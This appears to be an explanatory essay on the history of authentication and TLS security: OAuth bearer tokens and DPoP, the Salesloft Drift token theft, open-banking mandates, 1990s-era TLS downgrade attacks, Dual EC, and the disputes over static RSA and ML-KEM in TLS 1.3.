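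Authorization servers also lack a standard way to announce that they require DPoP for every token. Smith proposes one in *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP*. On 3 December 2026, Shekh-Yusef (2026) asked the working group in *Cal for adoption* whether to adopt it, with replies due by 17 December. Systems without old clients can require DPoP more easily. The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, requires it from every OAuth client.

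### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift read customers' sales and support records stored at Salesforce. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a notice to clients from the law firm McDermott, intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

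In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's security teams, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that the thieves exported large volumes of data from Salesforce customers from 8 to 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. On 9 August they also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The tokens worked even though some of the requests came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

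SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reported hundreds of affected Salesforce instances, and CPO Magazine reported up to 700 affected Salesloft customers. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the exports began. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google issued a public warning on 26 August and two days later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

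If the tokens had been sender-constrained, the stolen copies would have been useless unless the intruders could also copy the private keys. A company that stores thousands of tokens in one place may well store the keys next to them. Keeping the keys in dedicated hardware that signs requests but never releases the keys would have given much better protection. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the damage, since the intruders could query customers' accounts, users, support cases and sales opportunities, which is a lot of access for a website chatbot. Shorter lifetimes for access tokens would have helped less, because Salesloft had to revoke refresh tokens as well.

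### Signed requests again

In 2012 the working group dropped the idea of having clients sign their requests, but it has returned to it several times since. Richer (2021), in *HTTP Message Signatures and OAuth Proof of Possession (PoP)*, listed the earlier attempts: OAuth 1.0, the unfinished MAC tokens, a general architecture for proof of possession, and a draft on signed HTTP requests. The last of these, Richer's *HTTP Signed Messages* (2016), protected the token and, optionally, parts of the request.

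Richer (2021) tried again in June 2021 with *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures*, which used a general method for signing Web requests that another IETF group had nearly finished. The working group discussed the draft on 6 October, and the minutes of the IETF's *OAuth WG Interim Meeting* (2021) record unanswered questions about managing keys. The same day, the chairs, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef and Hannes Tschofenig (2021), asked for the group's views in *Call for Adoption*. Opponents replied that DPoP was nearly ready and solved the same problem more simply. Richer argued that people would use the general method with OAuth regardless, and that without a common profile each would do it differently. The draft expired in December, and DPoP took almost two more years to appear.

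The proposal is now active again. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that resembles DPoP at first. The client registers a public key in advance or introduces one when it asks for a token, and it signs the token request. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to the key. The client then signs each request to the service. This signature covers the method, the token and the full address, including the part after the question mark, which DPoP omits. A timestamp and a random value limit reuse.

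This restores much of what OAuth 1.0 signatures provided, without making services store clients' secrets. The new draft forbids shared secrets because any service that held one could forge the client's requests. Services hold only public keys, which they can use to check signatures but not to create them.

*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens* (2026) was still incomplete in July 2026. Its security section was a placeholder followed by six short notes, and Richer and colleagues had left themselves a reminder to explain when developers should choose this method over DPoP, mutual TLS or bearer tokens. The working group devoted a meeting to the proposal on 14 September, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal does not mean accepting it. A third way of tying tokens to keys would protect more of each request. It would also add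 another option that a client and a service might not both support, whereas almost all of them support bearer tokens.

### Open banking and FAPI

Banking shows how OAuth's optional protections can become compulsory when somebody outside the market can insist on them. Several countries require banks to let customers share account data with other companies' programs. Many of these schemes use FAPI, a strict profile of OAuth from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit standards body. A profile selects from a standard's options and makes some of them compulsory. The Advanced version of FAPI 1.0, final in March 2021, required mutual TLS to tie tokens to their clients. FAPI 2.0, whose security profile became final in February 2025, requires either mutual TLS or DPoP, makes PKCE compulsory and excludes the implicit grant. Request signing is less settled, even in FAPI. Authlete's *Comprehensive API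 Protection with Standard Specifications*, a vendor's list, marks FAPI's document on HTTP signatures as a draft.

The Foundation also publishes software that tests whether a product follows the profile. The software checks that a normal exchange works and also sends deliberately bad requests. In one test, it requests a token without presenting the client's certificate, and the server must refuse. Ordinary use would never reveal that a server issues the token anyway. Companies run the tests themselves and publish the results. Certification applies to the system they tested, not necessarily to every later configuration.

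Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to adopt common standards in 2017, and the scheme's security rules later followed FAPI. Brazil's open finance scheme requires participants to pass the certification tests. In both countries, a bank could refuse clients with weak security without worrying that they would move to a more lenient bank, a problem the ten calendar services could not solve.

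Banking was an unusually favourable setting, though. Companies that connect to banks usually need a licence, so there are fewer of them and the scheme's operators know who they are. Banks also had experience with certificates and were often liable for fraud. Open banking is good evidence that a mandate can get strong options into use, but it offers less guidance on how to do this when any program can request access to any calendar.

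### Repair dates

| | Implicit grant | Bearer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness public | October 2012, in the standard itself | October 2012 at the latest |
| Standard changes | January 2025: SHOULD NOT use | Alternatives in February 2020 and September 2023; January 2025: SHOULD use one; no ban |
| Major products refuse it | No common date; Google and Microsoft still offered it in 2025 | No general date; refused in schemes such as open banking |

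Formal advice against the implicit grant came twelve years and three months after a published warning about it. A lack of technology explains only the first three of those years, since PKCE existed from 2015. The risk of breaking existing systems probably explains why the implicit grant got only a SHOULD NOT, while the password method, which exposes the password itself, got a MUST NOT.

For bearer tokens, the delay came more from the lack of a usable replacement. The MAC draft stalled, the main browser supporting Token Binding dropped it, and mutual TLS suited only some clients, so most developers had no standard alternative until DPoP arrived almost eleven years after OAuth 2.0. Since then, the obstacle has been the same as in the calendar example. A service that refuses bearer tokens loses clients, and OAuth 2.1 will not require the service's competitors to refuse them too.

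## TLS before version 1.3 and the cost of keeping old options

OAuth 2.0 could drop signed requests because Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection that carries the token. TLS also stops outsiders from altering the traffic unnoticed and lets the client check that it has reached the right server. Its predecessor, SSL, came from the browser company Netscape. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) places the design, release and deprecation of SSL 2.0 all in 1995. SSL 3.0 replaced it a year later, and the IETF standardized TLS 1.0 in 1999, followed by versions 1.1 (2006), 1.2 (2008) and 1.3 (2018). Software makers usually added each new version without removing the old ones. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers published four attacks that relied on options from the 1990s that hardly anyone still used on purpose.

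### How a client and a server agree

Before TLS 1.3, a connection normally began like this:

1. The client sends the newest version it supports, a random number and a list of ciphersuites. A ciphersuite is a named combination of algorithms, such as one for agreeing on a key and another for encrypting the data.
2. The server picks a version and a ciphersuite. It replies with its own random number and a certificate, which links its name to a public key.
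3. The two sides agree on a secret. With RSA, the client chooses the secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. With Diffie-Hellman, each side sends a number derived from a private value, and both can then calculate the same secret.
4. Each side uses the secret to compute a check value over all the messages so far, and sends it to the other.

If an attacker deletes the strong ciphersuites from the client's list, the server receives a different message from the one the client sent, so their check values differ and they end the connection. In theory, then, supporting a weak option doesn't make the connection less secure when both programs also support a strong one.

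But the check value depends on the secret from step 3. An attacker who forces the two sides into a weak key exchange, and works out the secret before the handshake finishes, can forge the check value too. The defence against downgrades is therefore only as strong as the weakest key exchange the two sides can be made to complete, even if they would never choose it themselves.

### Export-grade ciphers

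In the early 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon. The only products companies could easily export were weakened ones, typically with 512-bit RSA keys and 40-bit encryption keys. The rules moved to the Department of Commerce in 1996 and were relaxed for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. An American server needed the weak ciphers as well as the strong ones to serve foreign browsers, so SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included both. The IETF included the weak ciphers in TLS 1.0 even though it had decided at Danvers four years earlier to disregard export policy.

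The legal reason for export ciphers largely disappeared a year after TLS 1.0 came out. TLS 1.1 prohibited them, and browsers stopped offering them. Many servers still accepted them because the code was still there and refusing an old client had no obvious benefit.

In March 2015, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA and elsewhere announced FREAK, an attack that exploited export-grade RSA. A bug in several TLS libraries made clients accept a 512-bit key even though they had requested a full-strength one, so an attacker only needed a server that still supplied the short key. The vulnerable clients included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 9.6% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains still supplied the short key, as did 36.7% of all servers with certificates that browsers trust.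 In later scans, the share had fallen to 6.5% among servers with trusted certificates, but only to 8.5% among the popular sites.

The US National Security Agency's public website still used an export-grade key. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers broke the key for about $100, although this gave them no access to the agency's network.

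Logjam followed two months later and exploited another old option, export-grade Diffie-Hellman. FREAK needed a bug in the client, but *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traced Logjam to the protocol itself. The server signs its Diffie-Hellman number, but the signature doesn't cover the name of the ciphersuite, so a client can mistake an export-grade reply for an ordinary one. Adrian and colleagues scanned popular HTTPS sites in March 2015 and found that 8.4% were vulnerable.

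Defaults made Logjam easier to carry out. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit prime, which came with the Apache web server. An attacker could do most of the computation once for that prime and use the result against all of those sites. The initial computation took the researchers a week, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

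The weak ciphers entered the standard because of a government rule and stayed in products for fifteen years after the rule ended to preserve compatibility, so company interest explains little of this history.

### Old versions left switched on

Some servers at the time mishandled the first message from a newer client and dropped the connection. Browsers worked around this by retrying with successively older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, point out that an attacker can trigger the same retries by interfering with the connection. The retries bypassed the check in step 4 because each one was a new connection in which the browser itself asked for the older version.

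Möller and colleagues at Google also found the POODLE attack, which exploits a flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption to expose login cookies and other bearer tokens. Mozilla (2014) measured SSL 3.0 in only 0.3% of Firefox's encrypted connections, but almost every popular site still accepted it. In the scans reported in Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment*, only 1,186 of about 560,000 popular HTTPS sites, or 0.2%, supported nothing newer.

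DROWN, an attack published in March 2016, used the even older SSL 2.0. No up-to-date client used that version, so administrators had little reason to worry about leaving it on. But many servers used the same private key for every version, and an attacker could use SSL 2.0 to decrypt modern connections. The attack also worked if a different server with the same key, such as the company's email server, accepted SSL 2.0. *DROWN*, the research paper, calls SSL 2.0 "not only weak, but actively harmful". According to the researchers' account in Graham Cluley's *DROWN attack*, 17% of HTTPS servers allowed SSL 2.0 and another 16% shared a key with a server that did.

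| Attack | Option that failed | Popular HTTPS sites affected | Wider scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE, October 2014 | SSL 3.0 | 96.9% accepted it | 96.9% of all HTTPS servers |
| FREAK, March 2015 | Export-grade RSA | 9.6% | 26.3% of all HTTPS servers |
| Logjam, May 2015 | Export-grade Diffie-Hellman | 8.4% | 3.4% of servers with trusted certificates |
| DROWN, March 2016 | SSL 2.0 | 25% | 33% of all HTTPS servers |

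These are shares of servers that left the option open, and not of servers that anyone attacked.

### Dual EC and Extended Random

The export rules were public policy. Another episode may have been a secret attempt to weaken encryption, and it also turned on optional features.

Encryption keys come from random number generators. In the early 2000s the NSA developed one called Dual EC, which the US standards agency NIST included in a standard alongside three others. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose Dual EC's constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict its future output after seeing a little of it. RSA Security had made Dual EC the default in BSAFE, a library that other companies built into their products, though most cryptographers assumed that nobody used it because it was slow.

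In every TLS connection, the client and server send each other random numbers unencrypted. Each number normally contains 28 random bytes, but the basic attack on Dual EC needs 30, according to Project Bullrun's *Extended Random*, an analysis by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange. An attacker has to guess the missing 16 bits, which raises the work from about 2^15 steps to about 2^31, a factor of 65,536. This is probably the source of the figure in BBC News' *NSA-inspired software sped up code-cracking efforts*, which reported that messages had become about 65,000 times easier to read. Extended Random was a proposed TLS option that would have made both sides send more random bytes, which is harmless with a secure random number generator but removes the need to guess when the generator is Dual EC.

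Eric Rescorla, a consultant, and Margaret Salter, an NSA employee, submitted the Extended Random draft to the IETF in April 2008. The Department of Defense had requested and funded it, on the grounds that "cryptographic parity" required longer random values. Bernstein and Lange found no way it improved security. The IETF never adopted it, but RSA put it into its BSAFE library. Researchers who examined a free version of the library in 2014 found the code switched off. In December 2017, a Google engineer reported that some ordinary Canon printers had it switched on (Green 2017, *The strange story of “Extended Random”*). The printers failed when they encountered TLS 1.3, because BSAFE had given Extended Random the same number as a feature that TLS 1.3 needs.

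RSA's motives are disputed. Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, cited two sources who said a $10 million deal made Dual EC the default. Dark Reading reported that RSA told Reuters it had not intentionally weakened any product and had removed Extended Random because it was unpopular. NIST kept Dual EC in its standard until April 2014, seven years after the public warning, according to slides by Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*.

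Most cryptographers accept the inference that the NSA kept the secret behind Dual EC, partly because of documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The inference that the agency wanted Extended Random in order to exploit Dual EC is weaker. Green believes it but concedes that absolute proof is never available in such cases. Ptacek (2015), in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?*, leans against it because the drafts openly named their government sponsor and mostly described government uses, which made it unlikely that common TLS software would turn the option on by default. The discovery of the printers two years later weakens that argument somewhat, since it showed that the option had reached ordinary consumer products, but it didn't show why RSA had enabled it. Green and Ptacek both say that Rescorla did not knowingly help to plant a back door.

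Ptacek also read the working group's mailing list and found no discussion of Extended Random when it was proposed. When a similar draft came up in 2010, one participant refused to support it unless the extra bytes had to come from a random number generator, which would help someone exploiting Dual EC. Another objected that vendors could use the option to covertly add private features to TLS. The IETF kept these options out of the standard, but mostly through indifference and a dislike of clutter. The IETF also had no control over what RSA shipped.

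### Withdrawing the old versions

Princeton CITP's *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security*, written a week after POODLE became public, explains that browser makers had kept SSL 3.0 because a browser that dropped it would lose some users to competitors and attract hardly any. The ten calendar services were in the same position. The post argues that the few major browser makers should have agreed on a common date five or ten years earlier. One reader objected that browsers had caused the problem by retrying connections with older versions, since SSL 3.0 would otherwise have endangered only those who had no better option.

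The POODLE attack quickly ended the deadlock over dropping SSL 3.0. Within a month, the share of 200,000 leading sites that supported it fell from 98% to 61% (PKI Consortium, 2014). Firefox and Chrome had disabled it by January 2015.

TLS 1.0 took longer to retire. In April 2015, the card industry's security council, whose rules bind businesses that handle card payments, decided that they had to stop relying on SSL and early TLS by 30 June 2016. That December it postponed the deadline by two years, after merchants, payment processors and banks reported problems with the change. It also exempted payment terminals that known attacks did not affect. Although the council could punish businesses that broke its rules, it delayed once to accommodate existing systems, then kept to the second deadline.

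In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. By then the two versions accounted for about 1% of connections or less. Mozilla dropped them in March 2020 but soon restored them because some government sites with information about COVID-19 still depended on them. Chrome, Edge and Firefox stopped accepting them by default that summer.

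The IETF formally banned TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 in March 2021. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) changed the earlier SHOULD NOT into a MUST NOT and amended more than 80 other RFCs that referred to the old versions, including the OAuth 2.0 standard. In 2012, that standard had recommended TLS 1.0 as the version that would "provide the broadest interoperability". Moriarty and Farrell deleted such statements without replacement and acknowledged that some systems would no longer be able to connect.

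Those who kept the old versions had a reasonable argument. Internet Explorer 6 could not use anything newer than SSL 3.0 with its default settings, and Mozilla accepted in 2014 that some sites could not yet abandon that browser's users. Weak encryption also stops a casual eavesdropper. At the time of POODLE, 41% of the million most popular sites offered no encryption, and another reader of the Princeton post asked why browsers should refuse SSL 3.0 while they still accepted plain HTTP. Mozilla's reversal in 2020 shows that the concern was real.

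The argument justifies allowing weak encryption for a client that has no alternative, but not exposing everyone else. Möller and colleagues recommended that browsers add a signal whenever they retry a connection with an older version. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection, because the retry should not have been necessary. This let old clients connect while preventing forced downgrades between modern browsers and servers, provided that both sides had installed the update. It would not have stopped DROWN, which exploited servers that used the same key for SSL 2.0 and newer versions. To prevent that attack, the server's operator had to turn SSL 2.0 off or give it a separate key.

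### How long the repairs took

| | Export-grade ciphers | SSL 3.0 | TLS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness public | August 1999, when researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key | October 2014 | April 2006 at the latest, when TLS 1.1 corrected it |
| Standard changes | April 2006 for TLS 1.1; May 2015 for all versions | June 2015 | March 2021 |
| Major products refuse it | Spring and summer 2015 | December 2014 to January 2015 for Firefox and Chrome | Summer 2020 |

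Firefox and Chrome dropped SSL 3.0 within about three months of POODLE, but TLS 1.0 lasted more than fourteen years after its weakness was known. Few people still used either protocol by the end, so the difference probably lies in the attacks. Engineers had found workarounds for the known attacks on TLS 1.0, which made another year of delay seem acceptable, but Möller and colleagues reported "no reasonable workaround" for SSL 3.0. Browser makers could also drop SSL 3.0 without waiting for the IETF, which banned it months after they did. They could do the same with TLS 1.0 once the four companies had agreed to move together.

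## TLS 1.3 and the dispute over removing static RSA

For most of the Web's first twenty years, secure connections usually relied on RSA key exchange. Engineers call it static RSA because the server keeps the same key pair for months or years. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, no longer allows it. Banks asked the working group to delay the new version until it met their needs, but the group went ahead without doing so.

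### What one stolen key opens

Suppose someone records a customer's encrypted session with a bank in 2015 and steals the bank's private key in 2017. With static RSA, the thief can read the old session:

1. The recording contains the secret that the customer's browser chose, encrypted with the bank's public key.
2. The stolen private key decrypts that secret.
3. The secret and the two random numbers in the recording yield the keys for the whole session.
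4. The same private key opens every other recorded session that used it.

With ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, both sides make up new private values for each connection and delete them afterwards. Here is an example with tiny numbers, in which both sides know the prime 23 and the base 5:

1. The client picks 7 and sends the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17.
2. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder for 5^3, which is 10.
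3. The client computes 10^7 and the server computes 17^3. Both get a remainder of 14, which is their shared secret.

An eavesdropper sees the 17 and the 10. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer can't feasibly use them to work out the secret numbers, 7 and 3, or the shared key. The bank's long-term key only signs the server's number, to prove that it came from the bank. A thief who steals that key in 2017 can impersonate the bank from then on, but can't read traffic recorded in 2015, because the 7 and the 3 no longer exist. This property is called forward secrecy, and TLS 1.2 offered it as an option.

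Static RSA was also vulnerable to an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998. An attacker could decrypt a recorded secret by sending a server many altered messages and observing its responses. Later standards included instructions for hiding the differences between responses, but in December 2017 Hanno Böck and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the 100 most popular domains still revealed them.

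### What TLS 1.3 left out

Eric Rescorla, by then at Mozilla, edited the new standard. In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018), the following are gone:

- static RSA and static Diffie-Hellman key exchange
- older methods of encrypting data, including the kind that POODLE exploited
- Diffie-Hellman primes of the server's own choosing
- compression, which could reveal secrets through the length of messages
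- renegotiation, a way to change the terms of an open connection
- DSA signatures and the MD5 hash function

Earlier versions of TLS had accumulated more than 300 ciphersuites, and TLS 1.3 started with five. The server's signature now covers everything the two sides have sent up to that point, including the client's list of options, which fixes the flaw that the Logjam attack exploited.

TLS 1.3 left few options, but not all of them provide forward secrecy. A returning client can send data in its first message, before any new Diffie-Hellman exchange. This makes pages load faster, but the early data lacks forward secrecy and an attacker can replay it. Two sides that already share a key can also skip Diffie-Hellman altogether, and they lose forward secrecy if they do.

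Researchers had mostly analysed earlier versions of TLS after publication, when products already depended on them, but they analysed TLS 1.3 while it was being drafted. Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks or proves that none exist within the model. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client if the working group added a planned feature for late authentication. The group changed the design. Other teams wrote proofs by hand or used different tools, and a workshop in February 2016 brought them together with the people writing the standard. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack that the earlier proofs had missed because their models left out connections in which two machines share a key and each can act as either client or server.

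### The banks' message

In March 2014, the working group's chairs asked participants to confirm the removal of static RSA. Two and a half years later, on 22 September 2016, Andrew Kennedy objected on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade association that represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Almost all of these companies ran TLS on their internal networks. They copied the traffic to separate machines, which used the servers' private keys to decrypt it.

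Kennedy said the companies searched the decrypted copies for intruders, malware and leaking data, and monitored them for fraud. Engineers also used them to trace a failed transaction through several layers of machines and find the fault. The law also required firms to keep readable records of what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote. Kennedy added later that day that a firm could fire an employee who got around its controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

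BITS had considered other methods. Monitoring software on every machine is harder to keep running than one inspection device, and the employee being monitored controls the machine. Exporting the keys for each session is difficult on busy servers because nobody knows in advance which session will matter. Devices that decrypt and re-encrypt traffic add delay and can fail. Kennedy asked the group to postpone its last call for comments until the standard contained a workable solution.

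The replies were mostly unsympathetic. The cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk (2016) wrote that if "the problem is the use of forward secrecy," the simple solution was not to use it. Another participant asked whether the banks really wanted weaker cryptography to stop insider attacks, since it might make larger ones possible. Hannes Tschofenig (2016) suggested that an architecture built on intercepting security protocols may never have been sound. Nalini Elkins, who spoke for network operators, wished that more of them would join the discussion. Rich Salz (2016) answered that they only had to join a mailing list. Elkins (2016) compared the group to people so afraid of engine theft that they bolt the bonnet shut and can no longer service the car.

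The banks' best argument was that they needed to decrypt traffic to find faults. Michael Ackermann (2016), who did not work in banking, said that his company had not wanted to spend millions on networks for debugging but had learned the hard way that it needed them. Someone had asked earlier in that exchange whether Akamai, Cloudflare and Google "magically" had no such problems. They probably had fewer, because they write much of their own software and can record what happens inside it, whereas a bank runs products from many suppliers. The argument about supervised employees was weaker, because a bank can only decrypt traffic passively if it has the server's private key, so the method never worked for messages to outside services. On its own mail and chat servers, a bank can save messages without decrypting network traffic.

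The working group's best argument was that it was writing one protocol for everyone. With static RSA, a thief who obtains the key that a bank's security staff use to read months of traffic can read it too, and clients cannot tell who has a copy of the key.

### Drafts for decryption inside data centres

TLS 1.3 left room for what the banks wanted because it did not require a server to choose a new Diffie-Hellman value for each connection. In November 2016 the cryptographer Matthew Green proposed using this in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. A company would create one Diffie-Hellman key pair and install it on its servers and monitoring machines. The servers would use it for every connection, so the monitoring machines could compute each shared secret from the recorded traffic. Yoav Nir (2016) pointed out that this was already possible and asked what its proponents wanted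 beyond a document describing it.

By July 2017 the proposal had four more authors and aimed for the standards track (Green, Droms et al., 2017). Supporters argued that without it some companies would send internal traffic unencrypted, which would be worse. Opponents replied that companies could still inspect traffic at either end of each connection. They also worried that the method would spread beyond data centres. A government could order a public website to use a key the government knew, and visitors would see an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection. The group discussed the draft in Prague that month without reaching agreement, and it expired in January 2018.

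Two of its authors, Housley and Droms (2018), tried to answer the objection about secrecy in *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* by making the client's consent part of the protocol. A client willing to have its traffic read would signal this in its first message. The server could then send the session's secrets, encrypted so that only the monitoring system could open them. A browser that never offered the option would be unaffected. But once browsers contained the option, an employer, an Internet provider or a state could refuse to carry traffic from anyone who left it off. Droms worked for Google by then, and Google's browser was among the main products removing static RSA, so a participant's employer is not a reliable guide to their position.

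In London in March 2018, the working group declined to take up the option. According to IP-Watch (2018), BITS responded in a press release that the IETF would provide "privacy for crooks" and practically forbid bank guards from patrolling certain rooms.

### ETSI's variant and official guidance

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a similar design called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, in October 2018. The server also reused a Diffie-Hellman key and shared it with monitoring equipment. The server's certificate was to carry a notice of this, but ordinary clients did not look for one. The IETF objected that the name made the design look like a version of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in early 2019. A public catalogue of security flaws lists the design as CVE-2019-9191 because it lacks forward secrecy for each session.

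In *TLS clients reject static DH*, Gillmor (2018) complained that ETSI had addressed "none of the concerns raised during the earlier discussion" and wanted clients to refuse connections to servers that use static Diffie-Hellman keys. A client can detect such a server by noticing the same Diffie-Hellman value in two connections, although a server that changes its key every day would be harder to catch.

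NIST was more accommodating, and in January 2024 it released a draft guide showing companies how to inspect TLS 1.3 traffic on their own networks. One method used a Diffie-Hellman key with a limited lifetime, much as Green had proposed. The others were exporting the keys of each session and decrypting traffic at a device in the middle. BITS had called both of these inadequate in 2016. The guide supports the banks' claim that they needed to inspect traffic, but it weakens their claim that there was no other way to do so.

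The IETF has since closed the opening that Nir described. At a working group session in March 2026, one of the chairs proposed moving a rule against reusing Diffie-Hellman values from the appendix into the binding text (Ti and Linker, *IETF 125 TLS WG Monday session*). Sean Turner put the question to the mailing list on 23 March (*WG Consensus Call*, 2026), and at least one participant preferred to keep the existing SHOULD NOT. Sandy Ginoza (2026), who was helping prepare the text for publication, noted that there appeared to be consensus for a ban and that a change had been merged on 9 April. The revised standard, RFC 9846 (Rescorla, 2026), came out in July, nine years and eight months after Green's first draft. NIST's limited-lifetime key seems hard to reconcile with the new rule.

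TLS 1.2 still allows static RSA. In November 2026, NIST (2026) announced that its revised TLS guidelines would "deprecate or disallow" static RSA in TLS 1.2. The 2019 edition said servers "should" support TLS 1.2, and the revision would change this to "may".

### Equipment that rejected the new version

While the banks worried about losing the ability to inspect traffic, browser makers were finding that some inspection equipment blocked TLS 1.3. The first compatibility problem was with servers. A server that does not know a client's newest version is supposed to answer with an older one, but scans in 2016 found that a few percent of web servers broke off the connection instead. Browsers had once worked around this by retrying with older versions, which made the POODLE attack possible. In TLS 1.3, the client instead writes "TLS 1.2" in the old version field and lists the versions it really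 supports in an extension, a labelled addition to the message that older servers ignore.

Middleboxes, devices such as firewalls and web filters that sit between client and server, caused a second round of failures. When Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome 56 in early 2017, a filter made by Blue Coat dropped the connections and cut off thousands of school computers in Maryland, so Google switched the feature off. Browser makers spent much of that year on trials, and Rescorla cites measurements in which "a significant number of middleboxes" misbehaved. A browser can lose users even if only 1% of connections fail.

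The solution was to make a TLS 1.3 connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 session, which middleboxes allow even though most of the usual handshake is missing. The client sends a made-up session ID, which the server repeats. Both sides can also send a message that TLS 1.2 used to announce the start of encryption and that has no function in TLS 1.3. These additions made the protocol less elegant but did not weaken its security.

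The same problem would return with every new feature, because equipment that has never seen an unfamiliar value may be programmed to reject one. David Benjamin of Google designed a countermeasure called GREASE, which the IETF published in January 2020. It works as follows:

1. The standard sets aside certain values that will never mean anything.
2. The client picks some of them at random and mixes them into its lists of ciphersuites, extensions and versions.
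3. A correct server ignores them.
4. A faulty server or middlebox fails immediately, while its maker is still testing it and few customers depend on it.

GREASE gives equipment makers a reason to handle unknown values correctly before a real feature depends on it. According to Ti and Linker, Vinicius Fortuna reported in March 2026 on tests of 10,000 domains using dummy versions of an extension that hides the name of the site a user is visiting. The dummy extensions caused no significant breakage. But GREASE only tests what it varies. When browsers started sending much larger keys to guard against quantum computers, some servers failed because their programmers had assumed the client's first message would always fit in one network packet.

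### ML-KEM alone or with a second lock

Those larger keys are part of a newer dispute over which options TLS should include. Forward secrecy protects recorded traffic if someone later steals the server's key, but not if someone learns to solve the Diffie-Hellman problem. A large enough quantum computer could do that, so an attacker might record traffic now and decrypt it years later. ML-KEM, a method that NIST standardized in August 2024, should resist quantum computers. It relies on lattices, mathematical structures that cryptographers have studied for less time than the older methods.

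The cautious choice is a hybrid, in which the two sides perform both a traditional and a post-quantum key exchange and mix the results, so that an attacker has to break both. Preuß Mattsson (2025) told the working group that by October 2025 the network company Cloudflare had at times reported ML-KEM in half of the traffic it measured, mostly in hybrids. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) put three hybrids on the standards track in August 2026. A separate draft defines ML-KEM on its own.

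Supporters of the ML-KEM-only draft made a modest case for it. Slides titled *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* presented it as a clean design "if PQ-only works for you", without the extra logic of a hybrid. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that some government buyers prescribe ML-KEM alone, that products already support it, and that the standards groups for Wi-Fi and mobile networks want a stable document to refer to. The draft is informational, and the IETF's registry will mark the option "N", meaning the IETF has made no statement on whether it is suitable. Dukhovni (2026) argued on a cryptography mailing list that publication would only tell people who had already chosen ML-KEM alone how to use it.

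Opponents saw leaving out the older method as a needless risk. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, estimated that the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. The client's ML-KEM key in the most common hybrid is 1,184 bytes, so dropping the older method shrinks the client's key data by less than 3%. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, who had analysed Extended Random, opposed the draft. Lange expected readers to take any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of its registry entry. Nadim Kobeissi, who had helped verify drafts of TLS 1.3, objected that ML-KEM alone gives up the guarantee that the connection stays safe if one component fails. Another critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, later wrote that the eighth revision had resolved his technical objections.

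Some participants wanted to mark the option "D", for discouraged. According to the slides for the November 2025 meeting, this would put ML-KEM in the same class as export ciphers. That seems too harsh for a method nobody has broken. Dual EC also came up again. Jacob Appelbaum observed that ML-KEM reveals raw output from the random number generator to the other side, and a warning was added.

| Date | Step |
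|---|---|
| April 2025 | The working group adopts the draft, and Bernstein begins a series of appeals |
| October 2025 | The steering group answers one appeal |
| December 2025 | The first last call in the working group ends without consensus |
| January 2026 | The Internet Architecture Board answers another appeal, and Bernstein repeats a further complaint to the steering group |
| March 2026 | The chairs again report no consensus |
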